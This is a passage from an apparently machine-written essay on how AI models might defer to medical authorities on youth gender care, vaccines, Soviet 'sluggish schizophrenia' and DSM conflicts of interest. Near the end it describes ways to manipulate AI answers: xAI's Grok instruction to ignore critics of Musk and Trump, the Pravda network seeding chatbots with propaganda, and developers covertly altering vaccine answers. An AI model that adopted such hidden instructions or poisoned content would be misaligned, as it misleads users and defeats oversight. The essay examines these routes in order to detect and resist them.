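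Politicians have pressured these bodies from both directions. A letter from the chair of the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees health policy, quotes emails in which a Biden administration official asked WPATH to remove minimum ages from its 2022 standards because they might encourage restrictions. The AAP had also warned that it wouldn't endorse the standards with the new age limits, and WPATH removed the limits. If the emails are accurate, the lack of age limits is weak evidence that WPATH's experts thought none were needed.

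The Trump administration has gone further. In June 2026 the Federal Trade Commission and four states sued WPATH, alleging that it had misrepresented how necessary the treatments are and failed to disclose side effects (Axios, *FTC sues medical group over trans care statements*, 2026). WPATH says its standards are professional guidance, not advertising. A month earlier a federal judge had blocked the commission's investigation, finding that it was based partly on "hostility toward WPATH's viewpoint" (The Washington Times, 2026). In October the health department sent medical organisations what it called a "final demand" to state their positions (HHS, 2026). The recipients included the AAP, the Endocrine Society and the American Psychiatric Association (Walker, *HHS Demands Answers From Medical Orgs Over Support for Youth Gender-Affirming Care*, 2026).

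If one of these organisations changes its position in the coming months, a model should report the new position with its date and check whether the organisation cites new evidence. The change could be sincere, but a threat of legal action makes that harder to tell.

### Why they disagree about what to do

Most of these bodies accept that the evidence is weak. The Endocrine Society rated it low for puberty blockers, the plastic surgeons call it low or very low, and WPATH wrote in 2022 that there were too few studies of adolescents for a systematic review of outcomes. The AAP's 2018 policy gave no formal rating, and in 2023 the AAP commissioned its own review. They disagree mainly about what doctors should do while the evidence remains weak.

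Supporters of treatment argue that waiting can do harm. A teenager who goes through puberty will develop a deeper voice or breasts, which only surgery or years of other treatment can partly undo. *Puberty Suppression for Pediatric Gender Dysphoria* describes studies in which the approach of puberty brought a risk of self-harm, and in which transgender women who had transitioned as adults wished they had been able to take puberty blockers. Doctors have used the same drugs for over 40 years in young children whose puberty starts too early, although those children stop taking them at the normal age for puberty.

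Those who favour caution reply that nobody can reliably predict whose distress will last. The plastic surgeons contrast chest surgery for gender dysphoria with breast reduction for pain, where doctors know that the operation helps and are uncertain only about how much. They argue that doctors don't yet know whether surgery for gender dysphoria helps at all, and that a minor may have to live with the result permanently. They also reject the claim that treatment is urgently needed to prevent suicide, because suicide deaths in this group are rare and nobody knows how much surgery reduces the risk.

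A simple calculation shows how two doctors could agree about the evidence and still disagree about treatment. Let *p* be the probability that a teenager's dysphoria will persist, *U* the harm of leaving persistent dysphoria untreated, and *R* the harm of treating someone whose dysphoria would have passed. Treatment has the lower expected harm when:

p × U > (1 − p) × R, which means p > R / (R + U)

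A doctor who thinks unnecessary treatment is as bad as persistent dysphoria would treat when *p* is above 50%. A doctor who thinks unnecessary treatment is three times as bad would treat only when *p* is above 75%. If *p* were 60%, the two doctors would make opposite decisions. The real choice is harder, because doctors don't know *p* and treatment may not remove the harm of persistent dysphoria.

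The Endocrine Society is unusually open about how it weighs competing priorities. Its guideline places a "high value" on avoiding unwanted physical changes and a "lower value" on avoiding potential harm from early use of puberty blockers. The plastic surgeons object that no good research shows whether fully informed patients and parents would weigh these the same way. Both positions are reasonable, and a model can report the two priorities without choosing between them.

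Weak evidence doesn't settle what the law should be either. In August 2025, Gordon Guyatt and other McMaster researchers who had worked on the reviews objected to people using them to justify bans. They argued that when the evidence is uncertain, patients' values should count for more. The plastic surgeons, despite their caution, also oppose criminal penalties for doctors.

### What the law allows

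On 18 June 2025, in *United States v. Skrmetti*, the US Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's ban on puberty blockers and hormones for minors with gender dysphoria. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the law classified patients by age and medical use, so the state needed only a rational basis for it. The justices left the policy to elected legislators and didn't decide whether the treatments work, so a model shouldn't cite the ruling as medical evidence.

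By February 2026, 27 states had banned gender-affirming care for minors, according to Michigan Public. People can still challenge these bans under state constitutions, but the results have been mixed. Montana's Supreme Court kept that state's ban on hold in 2024, while North Dakota's upheld its ban on 17 September 2026 (Iwasaki Milbauer, 2026, *North Dakota Supreme Court upholds ban on gender-affirming health care*).

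Legal treatment may still be impossible to get. *Even in Blue States, Hospitals Have Continued To Drop Gender-Affirming Care* (Brown, 2026) found that some Massachusetts hospitals had stopped providing this care because of federal threats, even though the state had passed laws to protect access. A CMS rule effective 13 October 2026, *Medicaid Program; Prohibition on Federal Medicaid and Children's Health Insurance Program Funding* (2026), ends federal Medicaid funding for these treatments for patients under 18, with up to six more months of funding for those already taking hormones.

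Other countries' laws are changing too. On 21 October 2026 New Zealand's High Court ruled that the government had acted unlawfully in banning new prescriptions of puberty blockers, according to baum (2026), in *New Zealand High Court Rules Puberty Blocker Ban Is “Unjustified Discrimination”*. The court left any new rules to ministers. A model therefore needs to look up the law each time it is asked.

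### How a model guesses where the user is

A model cannot directly detect a user's location. The app may supply an approximate location based on the device's IP address, or a more precise one if the user has allowed it. The model may also have details saved from earlier conversations. Otherwise, it must rely on the wording of the question. Someone who writes "my GP" and "mum" is probably British, and someone who asks about Medicaid is almost certainly American.

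All of these clues can mislead. A VPN can make a user in Texas appear to be in Amsterdam. Spanish is the main language of about twenty countries, and English is a common second language nearly everywhere. A grandmother in Leeds may be asking about a child in Houston, in which case her own location is the wrong one to use.

Models tend to assume a user is in the United States when they have no clues about location, as Flathers and colleagues' count of references to the FDA suggests. The resulting mistakes extend beyond disputed treatments. A British user in an emergency needs to call 999, not 911. Americans measure blood sugar in milligrams per decilitre and the British in millimoles per litre, so the same diabetes threshold is 126 in the United States and 7.0 in Britain.

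Researchers have studied how models' health answers differ between languages more than how they differ between countries. In 2023 Yiqiao Jin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 answered health questions correctly less often in Spanish, Chinese and Hindi than in English. Chen and colleagues found no such gap on their matched vaccine questions. Neither team kept the language the same and changed only the country, as they would need to do to find out whether a model applies the right country's rules.

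When the answer depends on location, a model can ask which country the user is in and, in the United States, which state. Some parents will be nervous about giving even a state, in which case the model can give the part of the answer that is the same everywhere and explain that the law varies.

### One question from three places

Suppose a parent writes: "My 13-year-old daughter says she's a boy and is miserable about puberty. Would puberty blockers help, and can we get them?" The parent's first question is about evidence, so the answer should be the same in England, Texas and California:

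"Researchers don't know whether puberty blockers improve teenagers' mental health. Some teenagers do better while taking them, but most studies can't show that the drugs caused the improvement. Blockers slow the normal increase in bone density, and little is known about their long-term effects. The Endocrine Society supports blockers for some teenagers after careful assessment. Sweden's health board and England's Cass Review advised against routine use. These authorities disagree partly about whether treating or waiting is riskier."

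The answer to the second question depends on where the family lives. As of December 2026, it would include:

| | England | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Ban on new prescriptions for this purpose outside research, indefinite since December 2024 | State ban for under-18s since September 2023 | Legal with a parent's consent |
| What the family can get | NHS assessment and psychological support | Counselling | Counselling, and blockers if a clinic still offers them |
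| Where to start | A GP, who can involve paediatric or mental health services | A paediatrician or therapist | A paediatrician, who can check which clinics are taking patients |
| Paying for blockers | Not applicable | Not applicable | No federal Medicaid money, so check other cover |
| If the child is suicidal | 999, or 111 and the mental health option | 988, or 911 in immediate danger | 988, or 911 in immediate danger |

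The advice to get help at once for a suicidal child is also the same everywhere, and only the phone numbers change.

A model could go wrong by letting local policy affect its account of the evidence. It might tell the Texan parent only about the health department's report and the Californian only about the AAP, and each would think that doctors broadly agreed with their state's law. It should also tell the Texan that major American medical associations support access to this care, and the Californian that Sweden and England have restricted it. Developers could test for this by sending the same question with only the place changed and checking whether any sentence about benefits or risks changes too.

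If the Texan parent then asks about treatment in another state, the model can say where it is legal and that many clinics have closed. It should also suggest talking to a Texas lawyer first, because in 2022 the state's governor ordered child protection officials to investigate parents whose children were having this treatment.

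## How could a medical safety rule be turned to political use?

If a developer's safety rule relies on a public body to define medical misinformation, an official could change what models tell people about vaccines by replacing the people who run that body. The official wouldn't need to pass a law or contact the developer.

### From an appointment to an answer

Suppose a developer's rules include the sentence "Do not make medical claims that national health authorities have identified as false." The rule is meant to stop quack cures. In the United States, the developer's staff take "national health authorities" to mean the CDC, so the model checks the CDC's website. A new health secretary then replaces the agency's leaders and advisers, and the new appointees rewrite a page. The developer's rule hasn't changed, but the next parent who asks about that subject gets a different answer, and the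 model may refuse to repeat the old one because it now counts as misinformation.

| Step | Who could notice | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|
| A developer forbids medical misinformation | Anyone, if the developer publishes the rule | Some policies are confidential |
| An authority defines misinformation | Careful readers of the rule | Many rules don't name the authority |
| An official appoints the authority's leaders | Journalists, legislators, courts and dismissed staff | Appointments are usually legal and routine |
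| The new leaders change the advice | The authority's scientists, outside specialists and anyone with a saved copy | The web address and design stay the same |
| The model changes its answer | The developer, if it regularly repeats the same questions | Each user sees only one answer |

In 2025 the appointments and the new advice were easy to notice. Kennedy's replacement of ACIP was national news, and reporters quickly compared the old and new versions of the CDC's autism page. The last step is much harder to notice, because engineers checking the model would find a sensible rule and a model that obeys it. A developer could ask its model the same few hundred medical questions every week and have a doctor review each answer that changed. That would catch the change, but it would also have flagged the new peanut advice after the LEAP trial, so the doctor would still have to decide whether each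 change was an improvement.

A rule that relies on the medical profession's consensus is harder to exploit, because an official would have to control the whole profession. The Soviet government came close to doing this in psychiatry.

### Sluggish schizophrenia

From the 1960s, Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed many critics of the government with "sluggish schizophrenia" and confined them in psychiatric hospitals. Andrei Snezhnevsky, the country's leading psychiatrist, taught that schizophrenia was much more common than doctors had thought, because it could start with mild symptoms and get worse only later. *Psychiatry as a Tool of Repression Against Dissidents in the USSR* (van Voren, 2011) reports that symptoms of the sluggish form could include "reform delusions", "struggle for the truth" and "perseverance", and that people with it could function almost normally. A critic therefore couldn't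 disprove the diagnosis by behaving sensibly.

*Abuse of Psychiatry in the Soviet Union* (Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, 1984) records a 1983 hearing at which a US State Department official gave examples. Soviet psychiatrists had diagnosed the dissident Edvard Kuznetsov with schizophrenia because he denied that there was a Communist moral code. They wrote that another dissident, Vladimir Borisov, misinterpreted his surroundings because he "takes the hospital for a concentration camp". The official had an obvious political motive for choosing such cases, but Soviet psychiatrists described the diagnosis in similar terms. *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia* (van Voren, 2021) recounts that in 1989 Anatoly Smulevich, one of the main researchers of the diagnosis, told American visitors that its symptoms included "anti-Soviet thinking".

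Schacht (2023), in *Was uns Schizophrenie heisst …*, traces the idea partly to the Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler's work on mild schizophrenia, and thinks it unlikely that Snezhnevsky designed it to lock up healthy people. But its boundaries were very loose. In a WHO study of several countries, a computer program reclassified schizophrenia cases from Moscow as non-psychotic far more often than cases from anywhere else.

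A small group also controlled how psychiatrists used it. Snezhnevsky edited the main psychiatric journal, and his follower Georgy Morozov ran the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, which examined prominent dissidents. Every psychiatrist worked for the state, and lower-ranking hospitals had to accept a diagnosis from a higher-ranking institute. When a psychiatrist in Tashkent found General Pyotr Grigorenko sane, the authorities flew the general to Moscow, where the Serbsky Institute declared him mentally ill. Anatoly Koryagin, a psychiatrist who examined dissidents independently and recorded his own diagnoses, spent six years in prison.

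van Voren (2014), in *Is there a resumption of political psychiatry in the former Soviet Union?*, estimates that psychiatrists diagnosed about a third of all political prisoners as mentally ill. Some of these psychiatrists knew what they were doing, but others seem to have been sincere. In the 1990s the Ukrainian psychiatrist Ada Korotenko helped to examine sixty former victims and realised that she could have written the original diagnoses herself. A model trained on the same textbooks would probably have made the same diagnoses, without any instruction to punish dissidents.

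The Soviet health ministry also changed the content of an international authority, the WHO's ICD-9, while keeping its name. The WHO's entry for "latent" schizophrenia included warnings that nobody had found a generally acceptable description of it and that the category was "not recommended for general use". Schacht compared this with the ministry's 1983 edition of the psychiatric chapter and found that the ministry had removed the warnings, added "sluggish" to the title and created new subtypes. A WHO translation into Russian already contained the warnings, so the differences weren't a translator's mistake. A Soviet doctor told to follow the ICD would have thought that sluggish schizophrenia was an internationally recognised diagnosis.

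### How foreign psychiatrists responded

In 1971 the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky sent copies of psychiatric reports on dissidents to the West and asked psychiatrists there to discuss them. The World Psychiatric Association, which represents national psychiatric societies, didn't take up the subject at its congress that year. In *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s*, Kosenko and Steger (2023) explain that many Western psychiatrists wanted fuller records first and hoped to settle the matter with their Soviet colleagues. Governments were also trying to improve relations between East and West.

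In 1973 the Soviet psychiatric society invited foreign psychiatrists to the Serbsky Institute. Thirteen from Western countries went, reviewed six dissidents' records and took part in examining one man. They drew no firm conclusion, but Soviet propaganda claimed they had confirmed the diagnoses.

The strongest Soviet argument was that foreigners couldn't question a diagnosis without examining the patient. The West German psychiatrist Walter von Baeyer answered it by looking at the reasons Soviet psychiatrists had given for diagnosing General Grigorenko. He concluded that Grigorenko's ideas about reform weren't absurd, bizarre or egocentric, as the delusions of someone with paranoid schizophrenia might be. A model can likewise assess an authority's published reasons when it has no patient to examine.

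At the association's 1977 congress in Honolulu, a motion to censure the Soviet Union passed by 90 votes to 88. Larger societies had more votes, and Time's *Censuring The Soviets* reports that only 19 of the 58 voting societies supported the motion. The delegates also adopted a code of ethics prohibiting the abuse of psychiatry, and voted 121 to 66 to set up a committee to review complaints.

Soviet psychiatrists refused to cooperate with that committee. Their society left the association early in 1983, before a Vienna congress that was due to consider expelling it. Melvin Sabshin, then medical director of the American Psychiatric Association, said in Psychiatric News' *Soviets Left WPA Under Expulsion Threat* that the vote would have been close but he believed the Soviets would have lost. The Christian Science Monitor's *World psychiatric meeting opens without Soviets* (1983) reported that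 Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia had also quit.

The association provisionally readmitted a Soviet society in 1989, after American psychiatrists had visited hospitals and interviewed patients. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Psychiatric Abuses Continue, Americans Say* reports that 24 of the 27 current and former patients they interviewed had a diagnosis of schizophrenia or another psychotic disorder. William Carpenter was on a team of four that interviewed recently released patients. He recalled in Psychiatric News' *‘Hyperdiagnosis’ Found Pervasive* that his team thought none of those patients had a psychotic illness.

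International pressure therefore had some effect, but the American visit came 18 years after Bukovsky's appeal. A model that waited for the world's psychiatric societies to agree would have treated the diagnosis as legitimate for most of that time.

### Drug-company money

Drug companies, like governments, could capture a medical authority. A company can sell more of a drug if a manual broadens the diagnosis the drug treats, and many of the people who write the DSM have received money from drug companies.

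*A Comparison of DSM-IV and DSM-5 Panel Members' Financial Associations with Industry* (Cosgrove and Krimsky, 2012) found that 69% of the DSM-5 task force reported ties to the drug industry, up from 57% for DSM-IV. The share was 67% on the mood disorders panel, 83% on the psychotic disorders panel and 100% on the seven-member sleep disorders panel. Doctors in all three fields often treat patients with drugs first. The American Psychiatric Association began requiring disclosure for DSM-5, but members didn't have to disclose unrestricted research grants, and they could still accept up to $10,000 a year from industry and hold up to $50,000 in drug-company shares.

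The association didn't publish the disclosures for DSM-5-TR, the 2022 revision, so Davis, Diianni and colleagues, in *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in DSM-5-TR*, used a federal database of payments to doctors. Of the 92 American physicians they could check, 55 (60%) had received a total of $14.2 million between 2016 and 2019. About 71% of the money was for research. Twelve people working on movement disorders caused by medication received $8.4 million of the total.

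The 60% figure includes people with very different financial interests. One physician received $2.7 million over the period, and another received less than $14.

Financial ties to industry don't prove bias. In The Transmitter's *Physicians who oversaw diagnostic manual's revision had pharma funding*, William Narrow, research director for DSM-5, said he saw no decision made to benefit industry. Alan Schatzberg, who edited the chapter on movement disorders, said it would have been hard or impossible to find enough experts without such ties. The American Psychiatric Association says it barred the revision's decision-makers from receiving more than $5,000 from industry and gave extra review to text by contributors whose interests might affect it. Lisa Cosgrove, who led the research on these ties, doesn't accuse anyone of deliberate wrongdoing, but she points out that outsiders can't rule out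 bias without transcripts or published reasons for each change.

Research on drug trials gives some reason for concern. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* cites an analysis in which the odds of a positive result were 3.57 times as high when a trial's lead investigator had financial ties to industry. Money may have influenced the results, or companies may have recruited these investigators for their most promising drugs.

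Publishing the ties may not solve the problem either. *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (2012), by the editors of a medical journal, warned that disclosure might make bias worse. Allen Frances, who chaired the DSM-IV task force, thinks money is the smaller problem. He told The Hospitalist (2024) that specialists who have spent their careers on a diagnosis will always want to expand it. A model can't easily detect that attachment from a payments database. Frances would let specialists advise, but leave the final decision to a neutral board with many primary care doctors on it.

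### Who has captured whom?

Kennedy gave conflicts of interest as a reason for dismissing ACIP's members in 2025, but declared conflicts had become much less common since 2000. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in 2025 that the share of members declaring one had fallen from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024.

Kennedy's critics accuse him of capturing the agencies himself. The best evidence is his own statement that he ordered the change to the autism page, together with Judge Murphy's findings about ACIP and the vaccine schedule.

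The administration's defenders can answer that voters elected a president who had promised Kennedy a large role in health policy, and that every administration appoints people who share its aims. They also see the old agencies as too close to industry, so they think Kennedy is returning the CDC to its purpose. These are reasonable defences of his right to appoint officials and change policy within the law, but not of the new statement about autism.

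His supporters also say that activists had already captured the professional associations now opposing him. On gender medicine, they can cite both the emails about WPATH's age limits and its dealings with researchers at Johns Hopkins University, whom it had commissioned to review the evidence. Documents from a lawsuit over Alabama's ban on youth treatment show that WPATH wanted to approve the researchers' articles before publication. An organisation that can block unwelcome findings may give readers a misleading picture of the research.

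WPATH's defenders can reply that organisations which pay for research often ask to see it before publication, and that the approval process didn't remove every unwelcome finding. The Hopkins team's 2021 review of hormone treatment reported less depression and anxiety, but warned that the evidence was weak and allowed no conclusion about suicide. Its publication shows that WPATH didn't suppress everything, but not what other articles might have reported.

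The best-known COVID-19 example concerns schools. In June 2020 the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) strongly urged that plans for the autumn begin with the goal of having pupils in classrooms. Trump cited this advice when he campaigned to reopen schools. In July the AAP issued a joint statement with the two largest teachers' unions and the school superintendents' association. The statement put more emphasis on local conditions and extra funding. Critics concluded that the AAP had changed its advice because Trump agreed with it.

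The AAP could reply that it never withdrew its June guidance, that the joint statement still said children learn best at school, and that infections had risen sharply in the meantime. Politics may still have affected the timing and tone. A model that summarised only the June guidance or only the July statement would have exaggerated the AAP's position in one direction or the other.

As an outsider, Kennedy could replace an entire committee, while the official who wrote to WPATH could only make requests. An association's own members can also capture it, without a public appointment that would alert anyone. WPATH's correspondence became public through lawsuits and political investigations. Nobody has searched most other associations' emails this way, so a model can infer little about their independence from the lack of embarrassing documents.

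### Two less visible routes

A developer could also change its own rules to please a government or a large customer. The federal contracts described earlier give companies a reason to do so. A developer that feared losing a contract could tell its model to say it is uncertain whether vaccines cause autism. It could also remove the AAP from a search index or change how raters score vaccine answers, and neither change would appear in a published rule. Only the developer's staff would know, unless outsiders tested the model regularly.

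There seems to be no public example of a developer changing vaccine advice for political reasons, but xAI's Grok shows how easily it could happen. In February 2025, users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it. Users caught the change because Grok displayed its instructions, which wouldn't have revealed a change to its training.

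The other route, which doesn't require anyone's cooperation, is for a campaign to publish so many pages that a model finds them when it searches or learns from them in training. In 2024 a network of pro-Russian websites known as Pravda published millions of articles that few people read, and researchers suspected that they were partly aimed at chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time.

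Newer chatbots seem to resist this better. NPR and NewsGuard tested them with false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported in August that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. The test covered foreign propaganda, not medicine. A medical campaign might do better on an obscure treatment that few reliable pages discuss, though on vaccines and autism it would have to compete with decades of published research.

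### Distinguishing a correction from capture

Some signs of capture are visible from outside, and they overlap with Goldman's tests for choosing between experts. Each of them can mislead.

| Sign of a genuine correction | What to look for | A case where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Published evidence | New studies that outsiders can check | Soviet psychiatrists published many papers on schizophrenia |
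| Normal procedure | The usual reviews, meetings and votes | Protests helped to correct the DSM in 1973 |
| Qualified members | Relevant training and research | Snezhnevsky was a distinguished academic |
| Agreement abroad | Independent bodies reaching the same view | Most foreign societies didn't support the 1977 censure |
| Recorded dissent | Published objections and divided votes | ACIP voted 8 to 3 on hepatitis B in December 2025 |

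Published evidence is useful only if someone independent can assess it. Harold Merskey and Bronislava Shafran examined the 1978 and 1983 issues of Snezhnevsky's journal and found 64 articles on schizophrenia. They thought a Western journal would have sent most of those they analysed back for radical revision.

Normal procedure matters because it gives critics a chance to find mistakes, but an association can also use it to ignore criticism, as the American Psychiatric Association did with research on homosexuality until activists protested.

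Members' qualifications show what they know, but not whether they are free to say it. Snezhnevsky belonged to the Soviet Academy of Medical Sciences and served on WHO expert committees. Two psychiatrists who had worked at his research centre described him as a talented scientist who put the authorities' demands ahead of the truth.

Agreement from foreign psychiatric bodies is good evidence when they judge independently. Before the 1977 congress, Soviet psychiatrists visited Bulgaria, Hungary, East Germany and Czechoslovakia to agree on a common position, according to the Bukovsky Archive's *World Psychiatric Congress* (2017). The archive's *Abuse of psychiatry, Western response* (2017) includes a 1976 Soviet document showing that two of the World Psychiatric Association's officers had accepted honorary membership of the Soviet society. The health ministry controlled that society so directly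 that its letterhead carried the ministry's name, and a model that treated the two as separate authorities would have counted the government's view twice.

Recorded dissent shows that members can disagree openly, and its absence from Soviet psychiatry was a warning sign. But three members opposed ACIP's hepatitis B vote, and Murphy still suspended the vote because of how Kennedy had formed the committee.

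Several signs of political capture can also mislead at once. When the American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from the DSM, the protests, the divided profession and the WHO's contrary position could have led a model to suspect that the decision was political. The model would have had to read Hooker's study to see that the protesters were right.

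## Which rule of deference holds up across the cases?

Whoever writes an instruction about medical authorities can't know which authority will be wrong next. The fairest way to compare instructions is to ask what a model following each one would have told people, using only the evidence available at the time.

### Six rules and five questions

These six rules cover most of what a developer might write:

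1. Follow the national agency. The model gives the current position of the health agency in the user's country.
2. Follow the leading professional association. The model gives the current position of the main association of doctors in the relevant field.
3. Follow the majority. The developer chooses at least five bodies that review evidence separately and don't answer to the same government. The model gives the position that more than half of them hold, or reports that there isn't one.
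4. Keep to a dated text. The model repeats a text that doctors approved on a stated date until they review it and change it.
5. Weigh the evidence. The model judges the studies by their design, size and relevance, and gives the conclusion they best support, whatever any official body holds.
6. Report the positions. The model gives each main official or professional position, with the name of the body and the date, and endorses none of them.

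The test questions come from five cases. A gay man asks in 1972 whether homosexuality is an illness, while the DSM still lists it. In 2005, a parent asks whether a baby at high risk of allergy should avoid peanuts, as the AAP advised on expert opinion alone. In late November 2025, a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, just after the CDC rewrote its page on the subject. In January 2026, a parent asks which vaccines a child should have, after the CDC cut the number of diseases covered by routine vaccination from 17 to 11. Also in 2026, a parent asks whether puberty blockers would help a teenager, when the evidence is weak and authorities disagree about what to do.

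| Rule | Homosexuality, 1972 | Peanuts, 2005 | Autism, November 2025 | Schedule, January 2026 | Puberty blockers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National agency | Wrong | Wrong in Britain | Wrong | Right about official advice only | One side only |
| Professional association | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Sound advice, but not the official schedule | One side only |
| Majority | Wrong | Probably wrong | Right | Depends on the bodies chosen | No clear majority |
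| Dated text | Wrong | Depends on the date | Right | Sound advice, but not the official schedule | Soon out of date |
| Weigh the evidence | Right, if done well | Right that nobody knew | Right | Incomplete | Right on the evidence, but can't settle the choice |
| Report the positions | Misleading | Incomplete | Misleading | Right | Right, if it explains the evidence |

These cases are a harsh test of deference because in each one an authority was wrong or authorities disagreed. On an ordinary question, such as the usual dose of a common antibiotic, the agency, the association and the majority would nearly always agree and be right. A model that weighed the evidence itself would add mistakes, as even the strongest model in the ChronoEvo test did when given the updated evidence.

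Deferring to the national agency works worst across these cases. It partly succeeds only with the January 2026 schedule, where a parent would at least have learned what the CDC recommended that month.

Following the AAP looks much better after 2025, and many states have reached the same conclusion, according to News From The States. But the AAP also wrote the peanut advice, and a developer who switched from the CDC to the AAP because of the autism page would be choosing an authority for its most recent success. For puberty blockers, the answer depends on whether the AAP or the American Society of Plastic Surgeons counts as the leading association.

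Following the majority of medical authorities doesn't protect a model from mistakes they all share. The American Psychiatric Association and the WHO both classified homosexuality as a disorder in 1972, and the AAP and the British health department both based their peanut advice on the same weak evidence. On the vaccine schedule, the result would depend on which bodies the developer chose to count. American medical associations mostly favour the older schedule, but a panel of European health agencies might well favour fewer vaccines, for reasons that don't all apply in the United States.

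The reliability of a dated text depends on its date. A text from 1999 wouldn't have included the AAP's advice to avoid peanuts, because the AAP hadn't issued it yet. A text from 2001 would have, and a model relying on it might still have been repeating the advice after the AAP withdrew it in 2008.

Weighing the evidence gives no badly wrong answer in the table, but hindsight makes this rule look more reliable than it is, because a model in 1972 might well have sided with the psychoanalysts. The rule also doesn't help when a parent asks what the official schedule is.

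Reporting each authority's position works well on the schedule and on puberty blockers. On autism, it would put the CDC and the AAP side by side as if the studies hadn't settled the matter. In 1972 it would have listed psychiatric associations that agreed with one another and left out Hooker, because she didn't represent any of them.

### Combining the rules

A developer can get most of the benefits by having the model use a different source for each part of a question. The model follows the current statutes and court rulings where the user lives on what is permitted. It uses the current manual's name for a condition and gives the edition. It relies on systematic reviews and large studies by separate teams for facts, and treats an official statement as further evidence only if the issuing body reached its view independently. When the user asks what to do, the model gives the local official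 recommendation, along with any serious disagreement and the reason for it.

The model should rarely need to second-guess a recommendation. If a guideline panel and its peers agree, the model can pass on their advice and focus on whether it fits this patient.

The developer also needs a way to notice when a trusted body goes wrong. It could choose a few peer bodies for each subject and start a review whenever one changes its position and most others don't follow. Doctors with no role in any of those bodies would read the reasons for the change. Until they finished, the model would give the old and new positions with their dates and explain what the studies show.

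The CDC's changes to its autism page and the January schedule would each have triggered a review the same day. Reviewers who also checked procedure would have found, two months before Judge Murphy did, that the CDC had bypassed ACIP on the schedule.

The reviewers shouldn't presume that a change is wrong. As an invented example, suppose guideline bodies make 1,000 changes in a year, of which 20 are bad, and the trigger flags 90% of the bad changes and 5% of the good ones. The reviewers would examine 18 bad changes and 49 good ones, so nearly three-quarters of their reviews would end in approval. The American Psychiatric Association departed from the WHO in 1973, and the AAP changed its peanut advice a year before Britain did. Both changes were improvements, and a model that kept to the old text during every review would have been late to adopt them.

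This trigger would never go off for errors that all the peers share. To catch those, a developer could set a date for re-examining any recommendation that rests only on expert opinion, and start a review whenever a strong study contradicts current advice. The peanut advice would have come up for review regularly. Hooker's paper should have prompted a review in 1957, but a panel of typical American psychiatrists of the time would probably have dismissed it.

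### A newborn in Texas

Suppose a parent in Texas asks in December 2026, "Does my newborn need the hepatitis B vaccine at birth?" The model has to establish which official recommendation is in force. On 16 December 2025 the CDC formally adopted ACIP's vote to drop the routine birth dose for babies whose mothers test negative, as Axios' *CDC drops hepatitis B shot recommendation for some infants* (2025) reported. After Murphy's ruling in March, the agency put back its schedules of 2 July 2025, including the birth dose, according to MHA's *CDC Restores Immunization Schedules After Federal Court Order*, a notice from a hospital association. (Georgetown's account dated the restored schedule to June 2024, but the birth dose was routine in both versions.)

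Trump's August order, *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (White House, 2026), places the hepatitis B vaccine under high-risk groups and shared decision-making, in a list it declares "the United States recognizes". A model told to follow official US advice could therefore use either the president's list or the CDC's schedule and get opposite answers. The Texas health department confirmed to the Texas Tribune (2026) that the order is a guideline, not a mandate, and that school vaccine requirements for 2026–27 haven't changed.

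A good answer could be:

Yes, doctors recommend it. The CDC's current schedule and the American Academy of Pediatrics both advise a first dose within 24 hours of birth. Babies who weigh less than 2 kilograms sometimes wait a few weeks.

If you tested positive for hepatitis B or don't know your result, the hospital staff need to know now. Your baby needs the vaccine within 12 hours and may also need an injection of antibodies.

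"If you tested negative, your baby's risk is low, but the vaccine still protects your baby if the test missed an infection or someone else at home has the virus. Up to 90% of babies infected in their first year develop a long-lasting infection, which can lead to liver cancer. Side effects are usually no worse than a sore leg or a mild fever, and serious allergic reactions are very rare."

"You may have heard that this advice changed. The CDC dropped the routine birth dose for babies like yours in December 2025, but a court suspended that change in March 2026. In August the president issued a list that leaves the decision to families and doctors, but it didn't replace the CDC's schedule. Texas doesn't require the dose at birth, so you can decide with your baby's doctor."

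The warning about mothers whose hepatitis B test is positive or unknown comes early because it's the only part where a few hours matter. Even the CDC's December 2025 policy kept the birth dose for their babies (Greenwood, 2026, *Hepatitis B Cases Could Surge Under New Vaccine Guidelines, Study Finds*).

If the parent asks whether two months would be soon enough, the model can give a more detailed account. Canada's advisory committee recommended in November 2026 that all infants get the vaccine, and it accepts a first dose either within 24 hours of birth or at two months (Ireland (2026), in *All infants should be vaccinated against Hep B, immunization advisory committee says*, reports the decision). American researchers have simulated both options, and ABC News' *Changes to hepatitis B vaccine recommendations could leave millions of children vulnerable* gives their results for 3.6 million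 babies, followed to the age of 20, under different policies for mothers who test negative:

| Policy | Increase in chronic infections | Still unprotected at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine dose at birth | (baseline) | 232,000 |
| First dose at two months | 19% | 474,000 |
| Shared decision-making | 83% | 1.8 million |

Most of the extra infections under shared decision-making presumably come from children who never get vaccinated, so a family that is certain to vaccinate at two months is taking a much smaller risk than the 83% suggests. The increases also start from a small number, since few babies of mothers who test negative catch the virus, and the results depend on how many parents the researchers assumed would decline.

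Many parents already skip the birth dose. In her study of 1.3 million American infants, Masters (2026), writing in *Why Hepatitis B Birth Dose Rates Are Falling*, found that vaccination within a day of birth started to fall in mid-2023, from 79.8% the year before. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Decrease in hepatitis B newborn vaccination could lead to disease resurgence*, reports a rate of 65.6% for the first half of 2026. ACIP's vote can't have started a decline that began more than two years earlier, though it may have added to it. Babies whose mothers had chronic hepatitis B need the vaccine most, and their rate fell from at least 97% to 93.9%.

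A model that simply followed the CDC would also answer yes in December 2026. In January it would have told the same parent that there was no routine recommendation, without mentioning that the AAP disagreed.

### Patients whom the guideline doesn't fit

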